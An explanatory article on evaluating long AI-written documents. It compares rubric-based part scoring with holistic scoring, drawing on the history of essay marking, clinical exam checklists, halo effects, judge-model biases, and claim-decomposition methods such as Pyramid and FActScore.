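# Scoring long AI-written documents by parts or as a whole

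## What does it mean to score a long document by parts?

Scoring a long document by parts means giving separate verdicts on small units of the document or of its quality, such as a single factual claim, a section, or a requirement the writer had to meet. The judge then reports these verdicts side by side or combines them into a total. The usual alternative is a holistic score, which is one judgement of the whole document, given as a number, a grade, or a preference for one document over another. Markers of school essays and clinical exams used both methods long before anyone applied them to AI writing. The choice has come up again because language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now write research reports, legal memos and essays that run to thousands of words. Developers need scores to compare and train these models, and readers need to know which documents they can rely on.

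Take an invented case. A city runs diesel buses, and its council wants advice on whether to replace them. A member of staff puts the question to an AI system and gets back a report of 2,000 words, about eight pages at double spacing. Someone could read it and give it seven out of ten, which would be a holistic score. Or the council could write down in advance what a useful report on this subject has to do. Such a written list is a rubric, each item on it is a criterion, and the judge usually answers each criterion with yes or no. The council's rubric has six criteria:

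| Criterion | What earns a yes |
|---|---|
| Clear recommendation | The report states whether the city should replace its diesel buses |
| Correct cost figure | The cost of replacement matches the city's own records and quotations |
| Ridership data cited | The report gives passenger numbers and names their source |
| Comparison with hybrid buses | The report weighs hybrids against the other options |
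| Air quality covered | The report deals with the effect on the city's air |
| Readable structure | A council member can find the main points without a struggle |

A verdict is the judge's answer on one criterion. Aggregation is the rule that turns the verdicts into one score, for instance by attaching points to each criterion and adding them up. A part score is the score for one group of criteria, such as those about accuracy.

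Rubrics differ in how finely they divide quality. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, distinguishes holistic rubrics, which yield a single judgement, from analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions separately, and atomic rubrics, which reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no proposition. An atomic unit is the smallest piece that a judge scores on its own. "Correct cost figure" comes close to being one, since the figure either matches or does not. "Readable structure" is much further from atomic, because it covers headings, the order of the argument and paragraph length, and a judge may well want to answer "mostly".

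A holistic judge can also use a rubric. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) follows an older usage from education, in which a judge applies all the criteria of a holistic rubric at once and those of an analytic rubric one at a time. For example, a judge could consider all six bus criteria together and give the report a single score of seven out of ten.

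### Why a long document is hard to score

The bus report has no single right answer to check it against. One good report might recommend electric buses, another might recommend five more years of diesel, and both could be defensible. Specialists disagree about documents like this more than one might expect. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired five experts to rank AI-written answers to research questions in computer science, three answers at a time, with ties allowed. Two experts ranked each set, and they agreed on 55% of the pairwise comparisons. Some of the disagreements were cases where one expert preferred an answer and the other called a tie. But the experts also valued different things. One expert's rankings followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another gave much more weight to whether the citations supported the claims.

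A further difficulty is that a long document can be strong in some qualities and weak in others. A report may be accurate but badly organised, or complete but off topic. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) includes a tie-breaking rule for annotators in such cases, which puts fit with what the reader asked for first, followed by usefulness, completeness and coherence. That order is sensible, but a reader with other needs could choose a different one. The list of qualities can also get very long. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI systems that write expert reports, draws on 80 published standards from 20 fields and has 7 dimensions, 25 subdimensions and 101 rubric items. A reader forming one overall impression is very unlikely to keep all 101 items in mind.

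Readers also often miss errors, such as a wrong cost on page six of the bus report, even when their job is to find them. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a study in which a journal gave 607 peer reviewers altered versions of three published trials, with nine major errors added. The reviewers found 2.6 of them on average.

AI systems do better on some tests of this kind, though unevenly. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a system that flagged nearly everything could have scored well. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had created by deleting information. This is one of the better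 arguments for a rubric, because a reader can easily finish the bus report without noticing that it never mentions hybrids, whereas a judge with "comparison with hybrid buses" on the list has to look for them.

An error's position also affects how easily a model finds it. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), a test on financial documents, models found errors near the end most easily and errors in the middle least easily. The models tested included small and older ones such as GPT-4o-mini, so stronger models may have less trouble with errors in the middle.

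Some of these errors reach the people who commissioned the work. According to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025), the consultancy gave a Canadian provincial government a healthcare report that cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases of AI errors that embarrassed governments. A reader scoring such a report as a whole might well give it a high mark, since an invented study looks just like a real one on the page.

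### Who does the judging

The judge may be an expert in the subject, a trained rater who follows written instructions, or a judge model, a language model that scores another model's output. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 recent conference papers in which people evaluated long AI-generated text for *Illusions of the Gold Standard*. Among the papers that described their judges, half used experts in the field, 31% used students, and 13% used the papers' own authors. The most common number of judges was three. Of the papers with more than one judge, only about half reported how much the judges agreed. Half of the 284 papers also used judge models.

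Judge models are appealing mostly because they cost less than human experts. Hwang's experts needed 45 to 50 minutes to compare three reports, which would be too expensive to repeat thousands of times. Some projects therefore combine model and human scoring. In the procedure described in *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (2026), a model proposes scores for how comprehensive and insightful a report is and how well it follows instructions. Human annotators then look at the evidence and revise the scores where necessary. This saves time, but annotators may drift towards the model's scores.

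Han and colleagues warn that a judge model given only broad criteria may examine just part of a report, focus on superficial features, or miss mistakes that a specialist would catch. Hwang and colleagues conclude that judge models are more like competent generalists than specialists. Their judge model agreed with the experts' overall preferences on 65% of pairs when the questions were in or near the experts' fields, and on 57% when the experts had written the questions themselves, on topics they knew very well. The conclusion is plausible, but with only 60 and 75 pairs respectively, the eight-point gap could easily be due to chance.

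### Reliability and construct validity

Reliability is how far a score would stay the same if the same judge, or an equally qualified one, repeated the judging. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, measured one kind of unreliability by showing four judge models pairs of summaries of 200 newspaper articles, then showing them the same pairs in the opposite order. The order doesn't affect which summary is better, but the most consistent judge reversed its verdict on 24% of pairs and the least consistent on 53%. These rates are probably higher than they would be for two very different reports, because the summaries were short and similar in content, and the judges could not call a tie.

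A reliable score may still be worthless. A word counter would give the bus report the same score every time, but that score would lack construct validity, which is how well a score measures the quality its designers want to measure (the construct). The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in 1995 that validity belongs to the meaning people draw from a score, not to the test itself. On this view, a high total on the council's rubric might be decent evidence that the report covers what the council asked about, but poor evidence that the council should follow the report's advice.

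In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick names two ways validity can fail. Construct under-representation means the measure leaves out part of the quality it is meant to assess. Construct-irrelevant variance means scores vary with something unrelated to that quality. Messick adds that "both threats are operative in all assessments", so the practical question is how much each one affects a given method.

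The bus rubric under-represents quality in a way that is easy to overlook, because none of its six criteria covers whether the recommendation follows from the evidence. A report could give the right cost, cite the ridership data, compare hybrids, address air quality, read well, and clearly recommend the option that its own numbers count against, and it would still earn six yeses. A holistic judge might catch this, since no written criteria limit what that judge may consider. But a holistic judge who skims page six also leaves part of the quality out of the score, with no record of the omission.

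Length is the standard example of irrelevant variance. In the first drafts that Zarei and colleagues collected, the longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons that produced a winner, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. When the researchers held every summary to a tenth of its article's length, the longer one won 57%. Judges may prefer longer text because it is longer or because it is better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates these explanations by giving judge models some pairs in which the longer answer only expands the shorter one, and others in which the shorter answer is cut off. On a scale where zero means no preference, Llama favoured the expanded answers by 0.44, while Claude leaned slightly against them, at −0.12. Both picked the complete answer over the cut-off one at least 88% of the time, so a judge can favour length itself and still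 recognise a complete answer.

Scoring by parts can still favor longer documents. A longer report on buses, for example, has more chances to mention hybrids and air quality, and a lenient judge may count a mention as coverage.

Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on what the test is meant to measure. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested an automated scorer for students' short answers on topics such as teamwork, where spelling should not count. Random errors in up to 30% of the characters barely changed the scores. The designers wanted this, but it would be a serious fault in a spelling test. Repeating the whole answer below the original lowered the average score slightly, from 3.11 to 2.82 on a five-point scale, whereas repetition had raised scores in an older kind of automated scorer.

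### What a finer breakdown gains and may lose

The council can learn from six verdicts that the cost figure in its report is wrong and the hybrid comparison is missing, and it can send the report back with instructions. It couldn't identify either problem from a single score of seven out of ten.

In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on AI-written research reports. They planted one flaw in a copy of each report and checked whether a judge model scored the original higher, counting ties as misses. When the judges scored whole reports, the best of 14 models succeeded on 47.5% of pairs. Scoring in smaller chunks with the same rubric raised one of them, GPT-5.4, from 38% to 55%. Each planted flaw was in a single passage, which favored scoring by chunks. Chunk scoring worked better for local faults such as missing evidence or poor expression, but scoring the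 whole report still worked better when a report had drifted off topic, which may not be obvious from any one passage.

The council is in the same position with its bus report. As it divides the score more finely, it learns more about where the report fails but may learn less about whether the report is good overall.

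## What did markers of essays and clinical exams learn?

School examiners began debating whether to give an essay one mark or several because two people marking the same essay often gave it very different marks. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton asked 53 readers to grade 300 essays by first-year college students on a nine-grade scale. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives. Every essay got at least five different grades, and 94% got seven, eight or all nine. The median correlation between two readers' grades was .31, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect relation. The researchers wanted to see how educated people disagree when nobody controls the grading, so trained markers should do better.

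### How holistic scoring began

British examiners had already found a remedy, which was to combine several quick judgements of each essay. *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985* (Haswell and Elliot, 2019) traces the method to a study from around 1934. Philip Hartog and Edmond Rhodes had ten experienced teachers mark 75 essays by general impression, then another 75 with separate scores for ideas, vocabulary, grammar and punctuation, sentence structure, spelling and handwriting. The impression marks covered more of the scale but were less generous. The psychologist Cyril Burt, who wrote the statistical notes, found that pooled impressions were more reliable than one teacher's mark. In 1940 the county of Devon tried the method in a real exam. Four teachers quickly and independently read each of some 2,500 children's essays, and the examiners averaged the four marks.

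If one reader's marks correlate with another's at *r*, the standard formula in test theory gives the reliability of the pooled marks of *k* readers as *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Diederich's readers reached a correlation of .31, at which two readers give a reliability of .47, five give .69 and ten give .82. Pooling helps because the readers' individual quirks partly cancel out, while whatever they agree about adds up.

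In the United States, the most influential test of pooling came from Fred Godshalk, Frances Swineford and William Coffman in 1966. According to Haswell and Elliot, they collected five essays from each student and had five readers score each essay on a three-level scale. They concluded that rapid holistic scoring was reliable and added information that multiple-choice tests did not supply. *Reliability of Reading of the College Board English Composition Test, December 1963* (1964) records how fast such scoring could be. In December 1963 about 80,000 candidates wrote a 20-minute essay for the College Board, which runs college entrance tests, and 145 readers marked them all within a week. Each candidate's score was the sum of two readings, so the average reader marked about 1,100 essays, which allows a little over two minutes for each in a forty-hour week.

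Haswell and Elliot count a method as holistic scoring only if the final score comes from at least two independent ratings, which is stricter than most current usage. This matters when someone cites the old essay research in favour of holistic scores, because the reliability in that research came largely from the extra readers.

### The case for separate marks

Pooling makes a mark more dependable, but it doesn't show a student what to fix. Stephen Wiseman, the Devon examiner who published the county's results in 1949, much preferred general impressions but granted that separate marks had obvious advantages for teaching. He objected that when he added up separate marks, the essay that was plainly the best often didn't get the highest total.

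In *Scoring Procedures for Assessing Writing*, Park gives several reasons why many writing specialists favour separate marks anyway. People writing in a second language often have uneven skills, such as good ideas and poor grammar or the reverse, and two such writers can get the same holistic score for opposite reasons. Inexperienced raters may also find it easier to judge one specific feature than to weigh everything at once. But separate marks take longer, and critics object that organisation, style and content depend on one another, so marking them as if they were independent misrepresents writing.

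Diederich's team used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying patterns behind many correlated scores, and found that their 53 readers fell into five "schools of thought". They named the corresponding factors ideas, form, flavour, mechanics and wording. Diederich later turned these into a marking scale for teachers, which became one of the most popular of its kind. But Haswell and Elliot point out that the factors were themselves correlated, and that analysing those correlations leaves a single general factor, so the same data can be used to argue for five marks or for one. The five factors also described groups of readers, each of which gave more weight to one quality. That seems to me a better argument for separate marks than for any particular list of five, because separate marks let readers apply their own weights.

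Early comparisons of the two methods were mostly inconclusive. In one British study from 1939, the analytic method separated candidates slightly better than general impressions did, but the 12 markers each used their usual method, and only three marked purely analytically. In the United States, Coward's *The Method of Reading the Foreign Service Examination in English Composition* (1950) compared "wholistic" and "atomistic" marking on 100 exams. The "wholistic" readers were told to use all ten grades and put most papers near the middle. The "atomistic" readers had no such rule, so Haswell and Elliot think the correlations between the two sets of marks may reflect the instructions as much as the methods.

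### The halo effect

Separate marks are useful only if they measure different things. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a person influences the ratings of that person's separate qualities. *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2022) distinguishes illusory halo, which comes from the rater's bias, from true halo, which comes from real overlap between the qualities. If one rater gives an essay high marks for both ideas and organisation, the marks alone can't show which kind of halo is present.

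Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2012), in *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring*, got round this by having different raters score different qualities. They trained six groups of 40 raters. Four groups scored one quality each: the development of ideas, organisation, voice, or conventions such as grammar and spelling. The fifth scored all four, and the sixth gave a single holistic score. Every group used a scale from 0 to 3 to score the same 2,000 essays by seventh-graders, and the researchers added up the marks of two randomly chosen raters per group. When raters mark only organisation, a mark they gave for ideas can't influence them. If the four marks correlate more strongly when the same raters give all of them, the extra correlation is a sign of halo.

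Every pair of qualities correlated more strongly when the same raters scored all four than when a separate group scored each one. The correlations ran from .42 to .63 with separate groups and from .55 to .75 with the same raters, a rise of .12 to .17 for each pair. Better marking cannot explain the rise, because raters who scored everything agreed with one another slightly less on each quality than the single-quality raters did, and noisier marks would normally correlate less strongly. Organisation contributed most to the halo and conventions least. This may be because organisation influences how raters judge the other qualities, or because of the order in which the raters worked, which the researchers did not record.

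The true overlap was also large. Marks from separate groups alone supported at best two distinguishable factors, conventions and everything else, and even these correlated at .85. Organisation and voice correlated at .99. The later journal version, *Differentiation of Illusory and True Halo in Writing Scores*, also reports illusory halo and at best two factors. Four marks on an essay like this therefore give the student perhaps two marks' worth of information, and less if the same teacher assigned them all.

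I would trust the direction of this result more than its exact size. The researchers could not assign raters to groups at random, and the group that scored everything was older, with 40% under 60 against 85% in the group that scored development. Settling on two factors was also partly a judgement, since a model with all four qualities did better on some of the statistical tests. Oddly, the scores from raters who judged a single quality also had something in common that the qualities did not explain. Perhaps people told to look only at organisation still react to the whole essay.

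*Assessment of writing ability in secondary education* (Schipolowski and Böhme, 2016), a large German study, found a similar division using a different method. It collected answers to seven writing tasks from 1,365 eighth-graders. Raters applied 14 yes/no criteria, and also a holistic scale with three broader scales for content, style and correctness of language. Both systems measured the same underlying ability, and correctness again stood apart from the other qualities. The holistic and broad scales were more reliable than most of the 14 criteria, but this comparison is a little unfair to the criteria, because a single yes or no carries less information than a graded mark and a total of 14 can be much more reliable than any one.

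Agreement between raters does not rule out a halo either, because raters swayed by the same good impression will tend to agree. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal*, a review of how employers rate nurses, cites a study of ten nursing homes in which independent raters agreed with one another but their ratings showed leniency and halo.

### Grading one piece at a time

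Markers can also grade a student's work piece by piece. Jönsson and Balan (2018), in *Analytic or Holistic*, randomly assigned 24 teachers to two ways of grading the English of four 12-year-olds, who had each written four texts. Thirteen teachers received one batch of texts at a time over a semester, graded each text, and then gave each pupil an overall grade. The other eleven received all 16 texts at once and gave only the overall grades. Jönsson and Balan call the first method analytic, although the teachers gave no separate marks for qualities such as organisation. The nearest equivalent for a long report would be grading it section by section.

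Pairs of teachers who had graded piece by piece gave the same overall grade 66% of the time, compared with 46% for pairs who had not. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was .60 compared with .41. Most disagreements were by one grade, and counting those as agreement raises the percentages to 94% and 90%.

The teachers in both groups wrote down nearly the same reasons. Of their 537 remarks about quality, about 40% were on style, and the only clear difference was that the holistic group mentioned organisation more often. Both groups also ranked the four pupils in almost the same order. So the teachers largely saw the same strengths and weaknesses but disagreed about what grade these deserved. Burt similarly wrote in the 1930s that an overall impression combines elements that readers may value very differently.

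The study is small, and the 66% and 46% come from many pairings of a few people who judged only four pupils. The teachers who judged piece by piece also had a semester to get to know the pupils' writing, which may account for some of their advantage. Jönsson and Balan admit that teachers who know someone will read their reasons probably give only respectable ones.

### Checklists and global ratings in clinical exams

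The problem is harder for medical schools because an examiner may have to mark a performance that lasts only minutes. Many schools use the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, in which students carry out a set task at each of a series of timed stations, often with an actor as the patient. The examiner fills in a checklist of yes/no items, gives a global rating of how well the student did, or does both. Checklists spread with these exams because they looked more objective than global ratings.

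*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) tested whether checklist scores and global ratings rise with experience. Medical students, family practice residents (qualified doctors still in training) and experienced family physicians each interviewed patients played by actors, and an examiner scored them both ways. The experienced physicians did best on the global ratings and worst on the checklists.

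The usual explanation is that a checklist rewards thoroughness. A novice who doesn't know which questions matter asks all of them and collects a point for each, while an experienced doctor asks fewer and gets to the important ones sooner. Hodges and colleagues followed this up in 2002 in *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*. They videotaped students, residents and physicians to find out how expert interviewing differs, because the designers of these exams had not usually taken levels of expertise into account. Glenn Regehr, a co-author of both papers, had reported with other colleagues in 1998 that experts' global ratings were more consistent from station to station than checklist scores and a better guide to ability. Giving the experts a checklist as well did not improve their ratings.

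*Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* (Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues, 2014) compared three scoring forms, using 144 Dutch residents at the end of a two-week course. Each resident treated one simulated patient for 15 minutes while a single rater watched. The rater used a checklist to note whether each of 8 to 11 critical decisions, such as supplying oxygen, was correct and timely. The rater also graded nine competencies from 1 to 7 and gave an overall mark out of ten for how well the resident could work independently in an emergency department. The overall mark correlated at .85 with the nine-item competency scale and only .19 with the checklist.

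The .85 is probably inflated, because the same rater gave both scores for the same short performance, and Lai and colleagues found a halo effect under those conditions. The .19 may be too low. In three of the four emergencies the residents averaged over 90% on the checklist, so it hardly distinguished between them, and in the fourth they averaged 40%. Their overall marks barely changed from one emergency to the next. Combining such cases in one correlation would weaken it even if the checklist worked well within each case. A written knowledge test provides some outside evidence for the broader scales. Its scores correlated weakly with the overall mark (.27) and the competency scale (.24), while the correlation with the checklist (.14) could be due to chance.

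Yes/no items did not remove disagreement among the raters. When eight of them re-scored videos of 22 residents, they agreed less on the checklist than on the overall mark. Conversations afterwards revealed that raters from different medical backgrounds disagreed about which items were relevant.

*The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine* (Read, Bell and colleagues, 2015) found the same pattern when 12 raters watched 12 students halter a cow, bandage a horse, suture skin, and put on a surgical gown and gloves. It points out that a checklist gives the same marks to a student who does every step quickly and one who fumbles until each step comes right. However, the raters always filled in the checklist before giving the global rating, which may have made the ratings more consistent. In *The risks of thoroughness*, examiners avoided this overlap by assessing 39 medical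 students with checklists and 57 others at the same eight stations with one global rating each. Read and colleagues report that the two methods performed similarly in that study and that the global ratings were at least as reliable.

The strongest evidence for checklists comes from *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* (Nielsen, Gotzsche and Eika, 2013). In the study, 15 interns, 15 cardiology residents and 15 consultants each made an ultrasound recording of the same healthy man's heart. An expert who did not know who had made each recording scored them all, first with a global rating from 1 to 5 and then with a detailed checklist. The two methods separated the three groups about equally well, with level of experience correlating at .76 with the global rating and .74 with the checklist, but the checklist was far more reliable.

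| Study | Checklist reliability | Rating-scale reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Dankbaar and colleagues, emergency care | .30 for correct decisions, .39 for timely ones | .50 for the overall mark |
| Read and colleagues, veterinary skills | .42 with novice raters, .76 with experienced ones | .70 with novice raters, .86 with experienced ones |
| Nielsen and colleagues, heart ultrasound | .95 | .61 |

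The researchers calculated these figures in different ways, so they can only be compared within a row. Nielsen's checklist was unusual in grading items from 0 to 5 and giving a 0 for any image the physician had failed to record. Two raters can hardly disagree about whether an image exists, which probably helped raise the reliability of the total score to .95. With the average checklist score in place of the total, reliability between raters fell to .66, close to the global rating's .61.

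The tasks also differed. The physicians had a list of the images that national guidelines require, and a competent physician records all of them, so thoroughness was part of the skill. In a diagnostic interview, an expert may do better by leaving things out. I think this difference explains much of the conflict between Nielsen's and Hodges's results, although Nielsen's graded items may also have contributed.

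Checklist scores and global ratings can agree closely at one station of an exam and poorly at another. Khan and Khan (2025), in *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, compared the two methods across 20 stations taken by 93 medical students in Saudi Arabia. The share of variation the two scores had in common ranged from 35% at one physical examination station to 87% at a patient management station. It also varied among stations of the same kind, from 44% to 85% across three history-taking stations in one exam. Khan and Khan recommend using both methods, with the checklist deciding who passes where the two agree poorly and the global rating helping with borderline students.

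Medical researchers use "global rating" to mean several things. In Read's study it meant grading six to eight qualities, each from 1 to 5, which an essay marker would call analytic scoring. The nine-item competency scale in the emergency study is similar. Much of the clinical evidence therefore compares yes/no items with graded judgements, and is weaker evidence on whether to score the parts or the whole.

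### What applies to AI-written documents

To reduce illusory halo, Lai and colleagues tested using a different rater for each quality, which was too expensive for most schools. A developer can do the same cheaply with a judge model by sending a separate request for each criterion, containing the whole document but none of the model's other verdicts. Judge models may also have halos, and the odd result with the single-quality raters is a reason to doubt that separate requests would remove them completely.

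Pooling is less straightforward with a judge model. Four Devon teachers each had their own quirks, and some of these cancelled out when the examiners averaged the marks. Averaging four answers from one model evens out random variation but leaves any bias the model has, such as a bias toward long reports. Several different models should do better, as long as they don't share the same biases.

I would be more cautious about assuming that a long AI-written report has only two distinguishable qualities. Correlations between marks depend on who is writing, and seventh-graders who organise well often have good ideas too. Current AI systems rarely make spelling or grammar mistakes, so a mark for conventions would barely separate their reports. Accuracy matters much more in these reports, and the rubric Lai's raters used had no mark for it. Those raters could judge an essay from the page alone, whereas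 the council has to check the cost of new buses against its own records.

School exams also measure people, using the essay only as evidence of what a student can do. At the University of Chicago in 1943, a quarter of students got a different score when they wrote a second essay three weeks later. In a 1951 study of Edinburgh schoolchildren, a second essay from each child would have raised the estimated reliability of the marks from .79 to .88. A developer comparing how well two AI systems write reports is in the examiner's position and needs many reports from each, while the council only needs to know whether the report it has is good.

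The clinical results on thoroughness matter for rubrics because an AI system can easily add another paragraph. A criterion that a report meets just by mentioning something may therefore be a poor sign of skill, like the questions on a novice's checklist. Yes/no items are still a good way to catch real omissions. If the bus report leaves out hybrid buses, that is a fault much like a missing ultrasound image. But I would want someone who has read the whole report to give a graded judgement of whether its recommendation follows from its evidence, because that is closer to what the examiners were judging in the diagnostic interviews.

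## How is a document broken into claims that can be checked?

Clinical checklists and the council's six criteria are lists that someone wrote before seeing the work, but a list can also come from the document itself. A person or a language model writes out each separate claim in the text, then checks the claims one at a time. Researchers call the first step claim decomposition, or splitting.

### Counting what several writers agree on

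In 2004 Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced the Pyramid method, which judges automatic summaries by scoring small units of meaning. Summaries are hard to compare because two people will pick different material from the same articles, and one person may pick differently on another day. The method therefore collects several human summaries and weights each piece of information by the number of summaries that contain it.

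*The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) illustrates this with six summaries of an industrial espionage case involving General Motors and Volkswagen. All six writers mentioned, in very different words, that a manager named Lopez left GM for VW, so this content unit has a weight of six. Three gave the date, March 1993, so it has a weight of three. Usually a few units appear in every summary and many appear in only one, which gives the pyramid its shape.

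A new summary's score is the total weight of its units divided by the highest total that any summary with the same number of units could reach. Suppose a pyramid has two units of weight 4, four of weight 3, and many lighter ones. The best possible summary of four units contains both units of weight 4 and any two of weight 3, for a total of 14. Six different combinations of units reach that total. A summary with one unit of weight 4, two of weight 3 and one of weight 1 totals 11 and scores 11/14, or .79.

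A very short summary can score perfectly on this formula by including only the heaviest unit. Nenkova and Passonneau therefore worked with McKeown to define a second version that divides by the best possible total for a summary of average human length. In a 2005 evaluation, this version separated the systems better and agreed more closely with other human judgements.

To use the method on its bus report, the council would have to pay several consultants to write their own reports, and the weights would be fair only if the consultants were equally good. The weights also don't measure truth, since a unit that no human writer included gets a weight of zero whether it is true or false.

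### FActScore, step by step

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, used small units to measure truth instead. They asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people and checked the results against Wikipedia. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, first split each biography into atomic facts, meaning short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and human annotators corrected the split. Other annotators then labelled each fact as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the question. For a text *y* and a source *C*, the score is

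*f*(*y*) = (number of atomic facts in *y* that *C* supports) / (number of atomic facts in *y*)

A system's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over only the questions it answered. Irrelevant facts stay in the denominator, so they lower the score as much as unsupported ones.

Suppose the bus report contains this sentence: "The city's 40 diesel buses carried 2.1 million passengers in 2025 and would cost $32 million to replace." It splits into three facts:

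- The city has 40 diesel buses.
- The city's diesel buses carried 2.1 million passengers in 2025.
- Replacing the city's diesel buses would cost $32 million.

The city's records confirm the first two, but the quotations from manufacturers come to $38 million, so the sentence scores 2/3, or 67%. A judge labeling the whole sentence would have to call it false or invent a label such as "partly true", which different judges would apply differently. The problem is common. ChatGPT's sentences averaged 4.4 facts, and 40% mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

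InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. These systems are long out of date, but many later methods follow the same steps.

"Not supported" doesn't always mean false. When Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts, they found that 23% were facts that would probably have appeared on the relevant Wikipedia pages if true, 17% were subjective statements, and 10% were annotators' mistakes. Similarly, the bus report could correctly describe a depot that is missing from the city's records.

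Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built automatic versions, which looked up Wikipedia passages and asked a language model whether each fact was true. For each of the three systems, the best automatic version came within two percentage points of the human score, but a total can be close even when verdicts on individual facts are wrong. ChatGPT judged individual facts better than a smaller Llama model did, yet it tended to pass unsupported ones, which made its totals too high. The Llama version, with an extra statistical check, made errors in both directions that largely cancelled out. Such errors are acceptable when comparing systems over hundreds of biographies, but the council needs a correct verdict on a single cost figure.

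The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia fit these assumptions fairly well, but the bus report fits them badly. Its cost figure would count no more than the year a route opened, and no record can confirm or refute its central recommendation that the city should replace the buses.

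### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of a document's claims that are true, or at least supported. Recall is the share of the required content that the document includes. FActScore measures only precision, so a bus report consisting of one correct sentence about the size of the fleet would score 100%. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she got back into the line of succession. In their tests, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4 gave about 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT 37, a difference the score does not reflect.

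One remedy is to set a target number of supported claims, *K*. Recall is then *S*/*K*, up to a maximum of 1, where *S* is the number of supported claims in the document. F1@*K* combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). If *K* is 40, a report with ten claims, all supported, has a precision of 1, a recall of .25 and an F1@*K* of .40. A report with 50 claims, 40 of them supported, has a precision of .80, a recall of 1 and an F1@*K* of .89.

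A target number of claims stops a short report from winning by saying almost nothing, but any true claim counts towards it. An AI system could reach a target of 40 with facts about the history of the bus depot and never mention hybrids. To measure recall properly, someone has to decide what belongs in the report. The Pyramid method uses human summaries for this, and the council uses a rubric. Another option is to split an expert's reference answer into claims and look for them in the report. Even a report with high precision and recall could still mislead through the way it arranges true claims.

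### How the split changes the score

The formula doesn't determine how many facts the bus sentence contains. One splitter might produce two claims and include the fleet's size in them, while another might produce three: "the city has buses", "the buses run on diesel" and "there are 40 of them".

| Split of the bus sentence | Claims | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse: passengers; cost | 2 | 1 | 50% |
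| Medium: fleet size; passengers; cost | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Fine: buses exist; diesel; number; passengers; cost | 5 | 4 | 80% |

The report has made the same single mistake each time.

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) found this effect in real data in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*. They ran several splitters over the same biographies, written by 12 models about the same 500 people, and the FActScores varied with the splitter. To compare the splitters, they also counted the resulting claims that the original sentences supported, which averaged 20.0 per biography for the coarsest splitter and 42.3 for the finest. They had designed the finest splitter around Bertrand Russell's idea that complex statements consist of simple ones about single properties and relations. It gave lower FActScores than most of the others, so splitting more finely doesn't always raise a text's score as it does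 in the bus example.

Some splitters also produce overlapping claims, such as "the buses carried passengers", "the buses carried 2.1 million passengers" and "the buses carried 2.1 million passengers in 2025". If the number is wrong, that one error makes two of the three claims false.

People and models don't always split text into the same claims either. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT produced more in 48 of those. Where the numbers matched, the wording was also very similar.

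### Claims that lose their context

A claim that made sense in its paragraph may not make sense alone. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) gives an example in which a splitter divides a sentence about Albert Einstein's work and prizes into two claims, one of which reads "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921." A checker given only this claim cannot tell who "he" is. Testing whether every name in the original sentence appears somewhere in the claims would miss the problem, because "Einstein" is still in the other claim. Tran and colleagues therefore check each claim separately and put the name back. They apply fixed rules first and let the language model repair its own split only once, because a model that fixes one claim may combine two others.

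Each detail added to a claim for context is one more thing that can be wrong. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) argue that a claim should include only enough context to stand alone. In the bus report, "it would cost $32 million" needs the phrase "to replace the city's 40 diesel buses" to make sense by itself. If the splitter also adds "with electric buses under the new state grant", an error about the grant could cause the claim to be marked false even though the cost figure is correct.

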